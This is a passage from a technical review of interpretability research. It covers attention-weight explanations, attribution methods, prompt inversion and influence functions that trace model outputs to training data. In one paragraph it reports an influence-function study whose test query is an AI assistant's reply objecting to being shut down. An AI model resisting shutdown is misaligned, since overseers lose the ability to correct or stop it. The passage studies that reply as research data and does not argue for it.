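Different attention weights can often produce the same head output. Suppose a head attends to three tokens whose values are the single numbers 3, 1 and 2. Attention weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. When a head of size $d_h$ attends to more than $d_h + 1$ tokens, infinitely many other sets of weights give exactly the same output. For a head of size 64, any prompt of more than 65 tokens is long enough.

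Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them, so the trained network might never produce their alternative weights for any text. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention weights. They then gave both the original and alternative weights to a simple diagnostic model that processed each word without its context. The diagnostic model performed worse with the alternative weights, so ordinary training had evidently put some useful information into the originals.

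They also rejected the demand for a unique explanation. On their view, attention can be one explanation of a prediction even if others exist.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that nobody should treat attention weights as the only possible reason for a prediction, while Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights can still be informative. Neither result shows how well the weights predict the effect of removing a word. Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a similar question and found that attention weights predicted the effect of setting them to zero, but gradients predicted it better. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how researchers afterwards relied less on inspecting attention patterns and more on removing heads.

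### Tracing answers to passages in the prompt

A transformer has hundreds or thousands of heads, and some may be better guides than others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore let a small model learn how far to trust each head. Their method, AT2, gives a passage $s$ in the prompt the score

$$\tau_s = \sum_h \theta_h\, \bar{A}^h_s$$

where $\bar{A}^h_s$ is the total attention that head $h$ pays to the passage, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and $\theta_h$ is the learned coefficient for that head.

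For example, suppose one head gives passage A 0.8 of its attention and passage B 0.2, while another gives A 0.1 and B 0.6. Averaging the heads gives A a higher score than B, 0.45 to 0.40. If AT2 has learned a coefficient of 0.1 for the first head and 1 for the second, the weighted sum is higher for B, 0.62 to 0.18.

AT2 learns the coefficients from ablations. For each of 2,000 examples, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the model 32 times, each time hiding a random selection of about half the prompt's tokens from every head. They then adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted how the probability of the answer changed. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but it only has to be done once. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run.

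To test the scores on new answers, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the five highest-scoring parts of the prompt and measured how much less likely the answer became. They also removed random sets of passages and compared the predicted ranking of the effects with the actual ranking. On both tests, AT2 did about as well as a method that needs at least 32 ablations for every answer, and better than gradients. Simple averaging worked much worse for one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, the model had to find the shortest field goal in a report on an American football game, and averaging gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word.

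Attention weights therefore contain enough information to trace an answer back to parts of the prompt, if someone first calibrates them against ablation. The calibrated scores inherit ablation's weaknesses. If two passages contain the answer, hiding either one may change little, and a score that adds up separate effects can't represent this well. AT2 also measures influence rather than support, so a passage may score highly because it misled the model.

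### Splitting attention outputs into features

AT2 shows which passage the heads used but not what they took from it. One way to find out is to train a sparse autoencoder on the output of an attention layer, as Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues did in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Each feature, meaning one of the autoencoder's learned directions, has a detection vector $w_f$, and because the layer's output is a sum over heads and positions, so is the feature's input:

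$$w_f^\top a_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; w_f^\top W^h_{OV}\, x_j$$

An experimenter can therefore see which heads activated a feature and which positions they read. Kissane and colleagues found features that several heads produced together, so examining one head at a time would have shown only part of how those features were produced. But the formula takes the attention weights $A^h_{ij}$ as given, so it doesn't explain why the heads attended where they did.

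These autoencoders also waste much of their capacity. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, trained one with a million features on Llama-3.1-8B, and 87% of its features were never active over 10 million tokens. They link this to attention outputs varying mostly within a limited set of directions.

Their main measure is effective rank. It takes the singular values of a large collection of output vectors, which show how much the outputs vary along each direction, and divides them by their sum to get shares $p_k$. The effective rank is then

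$$\exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right)$$

Two equal shares give a rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. For the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4,096, the results as a percentage of the width were:

| Measurement | Attention output | Feed-forward output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | about 60% | about 90% | about 90% |
| Directions with at least 1% of the largest variation | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |
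| Directions needed to avoid 99% of the damage from removing the output | 39.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

The pattern also held for GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. Much of it comes from the output matrix $W_O$, which shrinks some directions of the combined head outputs. When Wang and colleagues initialised the autoencoder's features within the directions that attention uses and trained it with a suitable optimiser, fewer than 1% of the features stayed inactive.

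Effective rank measures how outputs vary on ordinary text, not how many associations produced them, so a lower effective rank does not mean that attention stores less than feed-forward layers do. For example, a matrix that linked a million names to a hundred languages would need at most a hundred output directions.

### Replacing heads with smaller ones

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, tried to include the attention pattern in the explanation. Their method, Lorsa, trains a substitute for a whole attention layer. The substitute receives the same vectors as the original layer and learns to predict its output, using thousands of small heads, only a few of which are active at each position. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 small heads replace a layer's 32 original heads, and 128 are active at a time. The substitute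 has eight times as many weights as the original layer.

Each small head reads one direction, $w_v$, and writes one direction, $w_o$. Its activity at position $i$ is a single number,

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\; w_v^\top x_j$$

and it adds $z_i\, w_o$ to the output. The OV matrix of a small head is therefore one outer product, $w_o w_v^\top$, which is exactly one entry in the kind of associative memory that Nichani and colleagues analysed. In Pythia-160M, one small head dealt with Apple and its products, such as the iPhone, and another with years of birth and death. One that predicted a repeated "you" divided its work almost equally between two of the original heads. About a quarter of the small heads were spread over several original heads in this way.

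In Llama-3.1-8B, some small heads handled arithmetic. For the prompt "36+62=", three of them carried information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three descriptions, although no single head identified it.

He et al. had a language model describe what activates each unit, then scored how well the description predicted the unit's activity. They compared Lorsa's small heads with sparse autoencoder features in two ways at each layer of Pythia-160M. The small heads scored higher in 6 of the 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no clear difference in the rest. They are therefore about as easy to describe as autoencoder features, but that doesn't make them faithful to the original attention output. Part of that output remains unexplained, and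 the errors resemble those of autoencoders trained on the same layer, so both methods may be missing the same thing. Most of the small heads also never became active.

The attention patterns are only partly separate. Performance fell when He and colleagues gave the small heads simpler query and key matrices, so groups of 64 or 128 heads share one full-sized pair. As with transcoders, the outer products belong to a newly trained network, so they suggest which associations the original attention layer applies but aren't read from its weights.

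### Explaining attention scores by pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain why a head attends to a position without replacing the head. They work at the AI company Anthropic and studied its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method starts with sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream, which rewrite the vector at each position as a sum of features and a remaining error:

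$$x_i = \sum_s \alpha_s f_s + r_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_t \beta_t f_t + r_j$$

The attention score before the softmax is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$. Multiplying it out gives one term for each pair of features,

$$\alpha_s\, \beta_t\; f_s^\top W_{QK}\, f_t$$

plus terms that involve the errors. If a feature for "first name expected" has an activity of 2 at the current position, a feature for "name of an aunt" has 3 at an earlier one, and the matrix gives the pair 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. All the terms together give the exact score, apart from complications such as position encodings. The explanation is therefore only as good as the share of the score that falls on recognisable features rather than errors.

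One test prompt mentioned "Aunt Sally" and ended with "Aunt", which the model continued with "Sally". Earlier tracing had shown only that the model said "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally". Using the new method, Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads attended to "Sally" because it was a name and, more specifically, the name of an aunt or uncle. To check this, they removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from "Sally" only in the attention-score calculations of 3 to 10% of the heads. The model then gave other typical names for aunts. When they also kept the remaining heads' attention fixed, changing fewer than half as many heads had the same effect, presumably because later heads could no longer compensate.

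In a second example, which comes closer to stored facts, the model answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two fitted together, and others did so if they didn't. "Yellow" raised the scores of the first kind of head and lowered those of the second, while "red" did the opposite. Swapping the colour features in the inputs to these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first retrieved the colour of bananas and then compared it with the prompt.

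These heads seem more likely to check for agreement in general than to store the association between bananas and yellow in a QK matrix. Earlier layers had probably already added something about yellow to the vector at "banana". The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", which would be hard to explain if they stored fruit colours. The matrices of the heads that respond to a match also tended to give positive scores to vectors that resemble each other. The experiment can't settle the question, because it doesn't trace how the banana features got their content.

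The explanation has other gaps. The method accounts for scores one at a time, but the softmax makes attention to each position depend on the scores of all positions. A head may therefore attend to "Sally" partly because every other position scored low, and finding such cases still requires manual inspection. In a multiple-choice example, the heads' attention depended on a "correct answer" feature, but error terms hid how the model had identified the correct answer.

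### What an activation retains

All these methods describe an activation through features that someone or some training procedure has chosen. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, ask instead which inputs would have produced nearly the same activation. For an activation $z$ and a function $f$ that computes it from the input, they look for the set

$$B = \{x : D(f(x), z) \le \epsilon\}$$

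where $D$ is a measure of distance and $\epsilon$ a threshold, usually 0.1. If every input in the set has "John" as its subject but the rest of the sentence varies, the activation retains the subject and little else. Listing all possible inputs would take too long, so they train a second network to propose inputs for a given activation. They then run each proposal through the original model to check that it belongs in the set.

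In a two-layer transformer that counts how often a letter occurs, a head at the final position attended to the letter in question, but its output contained the letter's count and little information about which letter it was. Inputs that gave nearly the same head output had the same count but different letters. The attention pattern alone would suggest that the head copies the letter.

In the smallest GPT-2 model, InversionView's results matched earlier work for 23 of the 26 heads that help to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The earlier researchers needed specially designed experiments to learn what information these heads carry. Huang, Panwar and colleagues also report preliminary results on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. The sets for some upper heads reflected general knowledge about the subject, but these results don't show where that knowledge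 is stored.

The result also depends on the threshold, and the second network may fail to generate some kinds of input. If it never generated a sentence with a different subject, the activation would seem to contain more information about the subject than it does. The method hasn't been applied to models with more than 1.5 billion weights.

### Recovering a prompt and recovering training text

InversionView suggests that activations lose information, but Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost never lead to the same final vector. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final vectors is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set that random starting weights have probability zero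 of falling in. It is easy to construct weights that give the two prompts different final vectors, which rules out the first case. Gradient descent doesn't move the weights into that set either, so the result still holds after training.

They also compared the final vectors of 100,000 prompts in several models, about 5 billion pairs for each model, and found no two that matched. The smallest distance between two vectors in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62, and the threshold for a match was 0.000001.

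The two findings are compatible because they use different standards. The theorem requires only that two vectors differ, even if no later layer could use the difference. InversionView treats information as lost when changing it moves the activation by less than the threshold. The theorem also concerns the model's complete final vector, not the output of a single head, and assumes unlimited numerical precision. The final vector of the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers. At 16 bits each, they hold 12,288 bits, but specifying a prompt of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16,000 bits. Some long prompts would therefore have to share a vector at that precision, though most of them would be gibberish.

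Nikolaou and colleagues recover prompts in practice from the vectors at every position in one layer. Their algorithm, SIPIT, tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first vector, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts they tried on the smallest GPT-2 model, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Recovering the prompt from the last vector alone should be possible in principle, but they leave finding an efficient method to future work.

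SIPIT, applied to the Merkel prompt, would return "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". It would not return any of the pages the model learned her language from, because those pages were not in the prompt. They affected the vectors only through the weights, which SIPIT takes as known.

A similar search for the training text would have to start from the weights, and checking each guess would mean repeating the training, whereas SIPIT can check a guess by running the model once on a short text. The weights also hold far too little information to determine the training text. OLMo-7B has 7 billion weights, or 112 billion bits at 16 bits each, and was trained on about 2.7 trillion tokens. That is about 0.04 bits per token, so an enormous number of different training sets must lead to the same weights. A model can still reproduce particular passages, as the experiments on memorisation show,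 but only a small part of its training text.

The difference also matters for data protection. Nikolaou and colleagues point to a 2024 opinion in which Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model's weights are not personal data. That argument was about training data, but a company that stores hidden vectors from its users' conversations may be storing the conversations in recoverable form.

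## Estimating which training examples caused an output

A model's training text can't be uniquely determined from its weights, but a developer who has kept that text can ask what the model would have said without a particular document. If a model gives "German" as Merkel's mother tongue, and an otherwise identical model trained without one biography of her gives "Polish", then the biography was a cause of the first model's answer.

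This definition depends on a document's effect, whatever its content. A page that states Merkel's mother tongue isn't a source of the answer if the model would have said "German" anyway, while a page that never mentions her could be one. An answer often stays the same while its probability changes, so researchers usually measure the effect on the loss, the negative logarithm of the answer's probability:

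$$\text{effect of removing } z = \mathcal{L}(q, \theta_{-z}) - \mathcal{L}(q, \theta)$$

Here $q$ is the prompt together with its answer, $\theta$ is the model's weights after training on the full training set, and $\theta_{-z}$ is its weights after training without document $z$. A positive result means that removing the document made the answer less likely.

Measuring a document's effect on an output directly requires training the model again without that document. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) worked with 365 million passages in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, so they would have needed 365 million runs. One run per document might not be enough, because the measured effect is very sensitive to randomness in training, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence*. The difference between two runs may therefore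 have little to do with the missing document.

### Deriving the influence function

An influence function calculates how a model's weights would respond to a tiny change in a training document's importance, and uses this to estimate the effect of removing the document. The idea comes from statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

Training on $n$ documents looks for the weights with the lowest average loss, $J(\theta)$. Now give document $z$ some extra importance, $\epsilon$:

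$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \big[\, J(\theta) + \epsilon\, \mathcal{L}(z, \theta) \,\big]$$

Setting $\epsilon$ to 0 gives the original weights, and setting it to $-1/n$ removes the document. At the minimum, the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla\mathcal{L}(z, \theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

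$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla\mathcal{L}(z, \theta) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z, \theta)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Multiplying by $-1/n$ gives the estimated change in the weights when the document is removed. The last step is to multiply by the gradient of the answer's loss:

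$$\mathcal{L}(q, \theta_{-z}) - \mathcal{L}(q, \theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\; \nabla\mathcal{L}(q, \theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla\mathcal{L}(z, \theta)$$

Each factor has a separate role:

- $\nabla\mathcal{L}(z, \theta)$ is the document's gradient. Training on the document pushes the weights in the opposite direction.
- $\nabla\mathcal{L}(q, \theta)$ is the query's gradient, which shows how the loss on the answer responds to each weight.
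- $H^{-1}$ accounts for the rest of the training data. High curvature in some direction means that moving the weights that way would raise the average loss quickly, so removing one document shifts them only a little.
- $1/n$ is one document's share of the training data. It is the same for every document, so researchers leave it out when they only need a ranking.

Suppose both gradients are $(1, 1)$ and the curvature is 4 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second. The first direction then contributes $1/4 = 0.25$ to the score, and the second contributes $1/0.5 = 2$.

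A model with a single weight, $\theta$, is simple enough that we can compare the estimate with the exact answer. If the model fits the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 with the loss $\frac12(\theta - x)^2$, the best $\theta$ is their mean, 3. Removing the 6 lowers the mean to 2, so the exact change is −1. For the estimate, the gradient at 6 is $3 - 6 = -3$ and the curvature is 1, so $d\theta/d\epsilon = 3$. Multiplying by $-1/4$ gives an estimated change of −0.75.

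The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of all four numbers. Removing the 6 leaves only three-quarters of that curvature, so the actual change is $-0.75 / 0.75 = -1$. With a million numbers, the estimate would be off by one part in a million.

Adding the separate estimates for a group of examples gives an error that depends on the group's share of the data. The estimates for 3 and 6 are 0 and −0.75, which add up to −0.75. Removing both numbers, which are half the data, lowers the mean to 1.5, a change of −1.5 and twice that sum. If the group were 2.5% of the data, the sum would be only 2.5% too small. In a neural network the errors can be much larger, because the gradients and the curvature change as the weights move.

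### What the estimate means for a neural network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Large networks meet neither condition, because many different sets of weights can fit the data equally well and developers usually stop training before the loss has stopped falling. The Hessian can then have zero or negative curvature in some directions, and the formula no longer has a clear meaning.

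The usual remedy is to replace $H$ with $G + \lambda I$. $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number added in every direction. As Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, explain, the formula then approximates the solution of a different problem:

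$$\arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} D\big(h(\theta, x_i),\, h(\theta_s, x_i)\big) + \epsilon\, \mathcal{L}(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta - \theta_s\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises changes in the model's outputs $h$ on its training data. The middle term gives document $z$ more or less importance, and the last penalises moving away from the trained weights $\theta_s$. The solution is called the proximal Bregman response function.

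The estimate therefore describes how the finished model would change if it were adjusted slightly to fit one document better or worse, not how a model trained without that document would behave. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss events such as the formation of a complex circuit, where an early change affects much of the later training.

A document that the model has already learned well also tends to have a small gradient, because training on it again would change the model little. If the model learned Merkel's mother tongue from a page early in training, that page may therefore have little estimated influence by the end.

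### Approximating the curvature

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, which no computer can store or invert. Older methods avoid storing it by approximating the result iteratively, but they may need thousands of steps, each of which takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues instead used EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which simplifies the matrix in three stages.

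1. It ignores interactions between different weight matrices, so each has its own block of curvature values. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the input matrix of one feed-forward layer has 768 × 3,072 weights, or about 2.4 million. Its block still has about 5.6 trillion entries.
2. It uses the fact that the matrix's gradient at one position is the outer product of an error signal $\delta$ and an input $a$. If these two vectors are independent, two small matrices, $A = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top]$ and $S = \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]$, describe the whole block. Together they have about 10 million entries. Multiplying a gradient matrix $V$ by the inverse of the block then becomes $S^{-1} V A^{-1}$.
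3. It corrects for the fact that the two vectors aren't really independent. It keeps the main directions of $A$ and $S$ but measures the curvature along each combination of them. If a direction has a value of 2 in $A$ and 3 in $S$, the second stage assumes a curvature of 6. If the measured value is 10, EK-FAC uses 10.

EK-FAC was about as accurate as the older iterative method and much faster. But Grosse and colleagues measured accuracy against the proximal Bregman response function, a substitute for retraining the model, so the comparison shows only that EK-FAC approximates that function well.

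Computing gradients for every training document also takes a lot of computation, about as much as training the model, and a simple implementation would repeat it for every query. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this. In the first, they scored only 10,000 sequences that shared words with the query, which misses any influence from text with different wording. In the second, they compressed the query gradients enough to keep hundreds in memory, so they could use each training gradient for all the queries before discarding it.

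### Influence through feed-forward layers

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used this method on language models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest model previously studied with influence functions was an image model with 300 million weights.

A small number of training sequences scored much higher than the rest, but influence was spread over many, so typical outputs didn't seem to come from a handful of memorised texts. In larger models, the influential sequences also resembled the output in more abstract ways. One test query was a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential sequences shared short strings with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential sequence was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal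 asks its crew to stay, and the next was about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

Word order in the training text also mattered. A sequence had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer, which fits the reversal curse. For example, "German is the mother tongue of Angela Merkel" should have little influence on the output for a prompt that begins with her name.

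EK-FAC treats layers as independent, so the score is a sum with one term per layer:

$$\sum_\ell \nabla_\ell\mathcal{L}(q)^\top\, (G_\ell + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla_\ell\mathcal{L}(z)$$

Grosse and colleagues found that influence was, on average, spread about evenly over the layers, with the most abstract patterns in the middle ones. But they computed influence only for feed-forward weights and treated attention weights as fixed, so they didn't measure attention's share. They chose feed-forward layers because these contain most of a transformer's weights and because Meng and colleagues had located facts there. The results from Grosse and colleagues therefore can't count as further evidence that facts are stored in feed-forward layers.

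Their search also covered only a fraction of the training data, so there may have been more influential sequences that they didn't find.

### Tracing facts to training passages

Chang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on the English part of C4, a web corpus of 160 billion tokens, then searched all of it for the passages that most influenced the model's answers to 5,415 factual prompts. Their method, TrackStar, uses the gradients of all the weights except the token embeddings, so it includes attention. But it combines them into a single score, so it doesn't show how much attention contributed.

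TrackStar turns the gradient of each passage and query into a shorter vector:

$$g = R^{-1/2}\, P\, \frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad \text{score}(z, q) = \frac{g_z^\top g_q}{\lVert g_z\rVert\,\lVert g_q\rVert}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{V}$, the typical size of each weight's gradient, prevents a few weights from dominating. $P$ is a random projection that reduces billions of numbers to 65,536 while roughly preserving the angles between vectors. $R$ replaces the Hessian. It is calculated partly from the queries, which reduces the effect of wording that many prompts share, such as "is located in the following country". Even after the projection, the vectors for all the passages take up 87 terabytes.

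The final score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Dividing by the vectors' lengths stops long passages with large gradients from filling the top of every ranking. It also removes the size of each passage's effect, so the score can rank passages but no longer estimates how much the answer's loss would change without them.

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, and Gecko, which compares the meanings of texts. For each fact, they used a classifier to check whether any of the ten highest-ranked passages stated it. They measured influence with what they call a tail-patch test, training the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recording the change in the answer's probability.

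| Ranking method | Facts stated in at least one of the top ten passages | Average rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |
| TrackStar without $R$ and length normalisation | 1.5% | 0.04 |

TrackStar found passages with a much larger effect on the model, but those passages were less likely to state the fact. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points, while training on the sentences TrackStar selected raised it by 0.90 points.

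The tail-patch test somewhat favours gradient methods, because the effect of one small training step depends mainly on how well the passage's gradient aligns with the query's, and TrackStar measures something very similar. The test also measures the effect of seeing a passage once more, which may differ from the effect of never having seen it.

Many of the top passages affected the answer without stating the fact. For facts that appeared 100 to 1,000 times in the corpus, close to 40% of the top passages stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched the name of the subject or the answer. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a professor who shares only his first name. The model may have guessed the city from an Ethiopian name, just as it could guess "Japanese" from "Hiro". For the native language of Carel Steven Adama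 van Sheltema, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, which supports "Dutch" indirectly. Some results were noise, such as the top passage for Cadillac's origin in Detroit, which was an announcement for a comics podcast.

The most common facts also had fewer top passages that stated them. Chang and colleagues attribute this partly to flawed prompts and partly to the small gradients of facts the model learned early in training.

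The method can also help explain mistakes. Among 1,592 prompts that the model got wrong, 28.5% had a top passage supporting the wrong answer. Many of those answers were correct alternatives, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais when the expected answer was "comedian". For the other mistakes, most top passages matched only part of the prompt or answer, which suggests the model was guessing.

Influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models grew and trained for longer, but the two kinds of ranking still differed considerably for a model with 8 billion parameters.

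### Tracing attention heads to training data

The studies so far trace an answer to documents through many weights at once. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, instead look for the training samples that shaped one attention head. They change the influence function in two ways:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\,\nabla_{\text{head}}\,\mathcal{L}(z, \theta)^\top\; \hat{H}_{\text{head}}^{-1}\; \nabla_{\text{head}}\, f(\theta)$$

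The gradients and the approximate Hessian cover only that head's weights. The loss on an answer is replaced by $f$, which measures how well the head performs its task. The formula has a minus sign because it describes giving a sample more importance rather than removing it. A positive score means that training more on the sample should strengthen the head.

The main experiments concern induction heads, which continue repeated sequences by copying. To measure this skill, Chen and colleagues generate random blocks of tokens and repeat each block. At each repeated token, they add up the head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token:

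$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_t u_{y_t}^\top\, r_t$$

where $M$ is the number of sequences, $r_t$ is the head's output at position $t$, and $u_{y_t}$ is the unembedding vector of the token that followed the earlier occurrence.

One method for estimating the influence of training examples uses EK-FAC to approximate the Hessian. It puts the query and key weights in one block because together they determine where a head attends. The value and output weights each have their own block, and the final score is the sum of the results from all three. Comparing these results could help separate training data that affect where a head attends from data that affect what it outputs.

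Previous-token heads, the second type studied, attend to the token just before the current one. For these heads, $f$ is the average attention to that token in random text, and the formula includes only query and key weights.

Chen and colleagues trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights. For each model, they scored every training sample from the period when the head's skill rose most sharply, about 700,000 to 1.2 million samples. They then repeated the training with up to about 10% of the samples changed. In the deletion runs, they kept the highest-scoring samples from affecting the weights, and in the duplication runs, they trained the model on extra copies of them.

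Deleting the samples selected by score delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads develop sooner. Doing the same with an equal number of random samples had no comparable effect, so the selected samples did affect the heads' development. This evidence is stronger than that from a tail-patch test because the models were retrained.

Many of the top samples for induction heads were highly repetitive. They included XML files with recurring tags, LaTeX documents, program code, database entries and a meaningless repeated string. This makes sense because a head that copies earlier sequences reduces the loss most on text that repeats itself.

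Nevertheless, the heads eventually reached similar scores whether Chen and colleagues deleted the top samples, duplicated them or left them alone. The skill even kept developing when a random 95% of the samples in the period had no effect on the weights. By the counterfactual definition, the top samples made the heads appear earlier, but the finished heads would have been much the same without them.

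### Why this traces a skill

These results trace a head's ability to copy, but they don't show that the head stores any sentence from the training data. The test sequences are random, so storing an XML file wouldn't help the head complete them. The head has to learn a rule that works for any repeated tokens.

The influential samples were also interchangeable. In Pythia-14M, different induction heads shared many of them, and high-scoring samples from one stage of training could replace those from another. Chen and colleagues then had a language model describe the patterns in the top samples and write programs to generate new text with the same structure. Adding this text raised the induction score by 10 to 16% at the end of the training period but had little effect on the models' loss on factual questions. These results are consistent with induction being a general skill, which many different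 repetitive texts can produce, rather than a stored sentence, which would depend on particular text.

To trace a stored fact instead, an experimenter could set $f$ to the head's contribution to "German" for Merkel minus its contribution for an invented person with a similar name. Without the subtraction, documents that taught the head to associate fragments of the name with "German" would also score highly. Retraining without the highest-scoring documents would then show whether the head had learned something about Merkel from them.

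The formula also leaves out indirect effects. An induction head often relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so data that improve the earlier head can help the induction head without directly affecting its weights. In Pythia-160M, some heads stopped working as induction heads during the experiments, and others may have taken over. The history of one head can therefore be an incomplete account of how the model learned the skill.

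Chen and colleagues also computed scores for the 1- and 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 models, but they only inspected the top-scoring samples and didn't retrain either model without them. So it isn't known whether the scores predict the effect of removing data in larger models.

### Comparing the scores with retraining

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly on most of the language-model tasks they tried. They blamed errors in the approximate Hessian and fine-tuning runs that may not have converged. Their more basic objection was that a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour. Experiments from 2026 had more mixed results.

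The clearest success involves large groups of sentences that support a grammatical rule. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained five models with about 67 million weights on Wikipedia and tested them on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena. Whether the model prefers the right sentence is a yes-or-no result with no useful gradient, so they calculated influence on a smooth loss instead:

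$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x^+) - s(x^-)\big)$$

The scores $s(x^+)$ and $s(x^-)$ are the log-probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and the function $\sigma$ maps their difference to a number between 0 and 1. The loss is high when the model assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical sentence.

For each phenomenon, Dai and colleagues set aside the sentences that contained it and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the data. They then retrained with the same initial weights and data order. For every phenomenon in all five models, accuracy on pairs they hadn't used to calculate influence fell further than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, compared with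 only 0.3 for removing another phenomenon's. The influential sentences were therefore specific to each rule, not just helpful to the model in general.

The largest drops were mostly in phenomena the original models had barely learned, so the method may have less effect on behaviour the models had learned well.

Facts have proved harder to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences supporting particular facts or grammatical rules. One model was trained on 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text and another on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For facts that a model had gotten right, they removed every sentence they could find that named both the subject and the answer. They also removed sentences that named only one of them, unless that name was very common.

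More than half of the correct answers didn't depend on the sentences that seemed to be their source. Based on the reported accuracy, the model trained on openly licensed text originally got roughly 113 of 601 facts right, and it lost only 52 of those when retrained without the sentences. The Wikipedia model originally got roughly 660 of 3,221 facts right and lost 261. The retrained models may have produced the remaining correct answers from general patterns, or the filter may have missed some wordings.

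Sindlinger and colleagues then checked whether influence scores could find the removed sentences in the cases where removal had mattered. They ranked sentences by how much more they supported the correct answer than a wrong one:

$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(z) = \mathcal{I}(z, \text{correct}) - \mathcal{I}(z, \text{wrong})$$

For grammar, the share of relevant sentences among the top ten ranged from at most 30% for reflexives, such as "himself", to 86% for sentences with "there are". For facts, the share was at most 35% in the openly licensed text and 26% in Wikipedia. K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the last correction, worked best for grammar, and TrackStar worked best for facts. Comparing gradients without correcting for curvature consistently worked worst.

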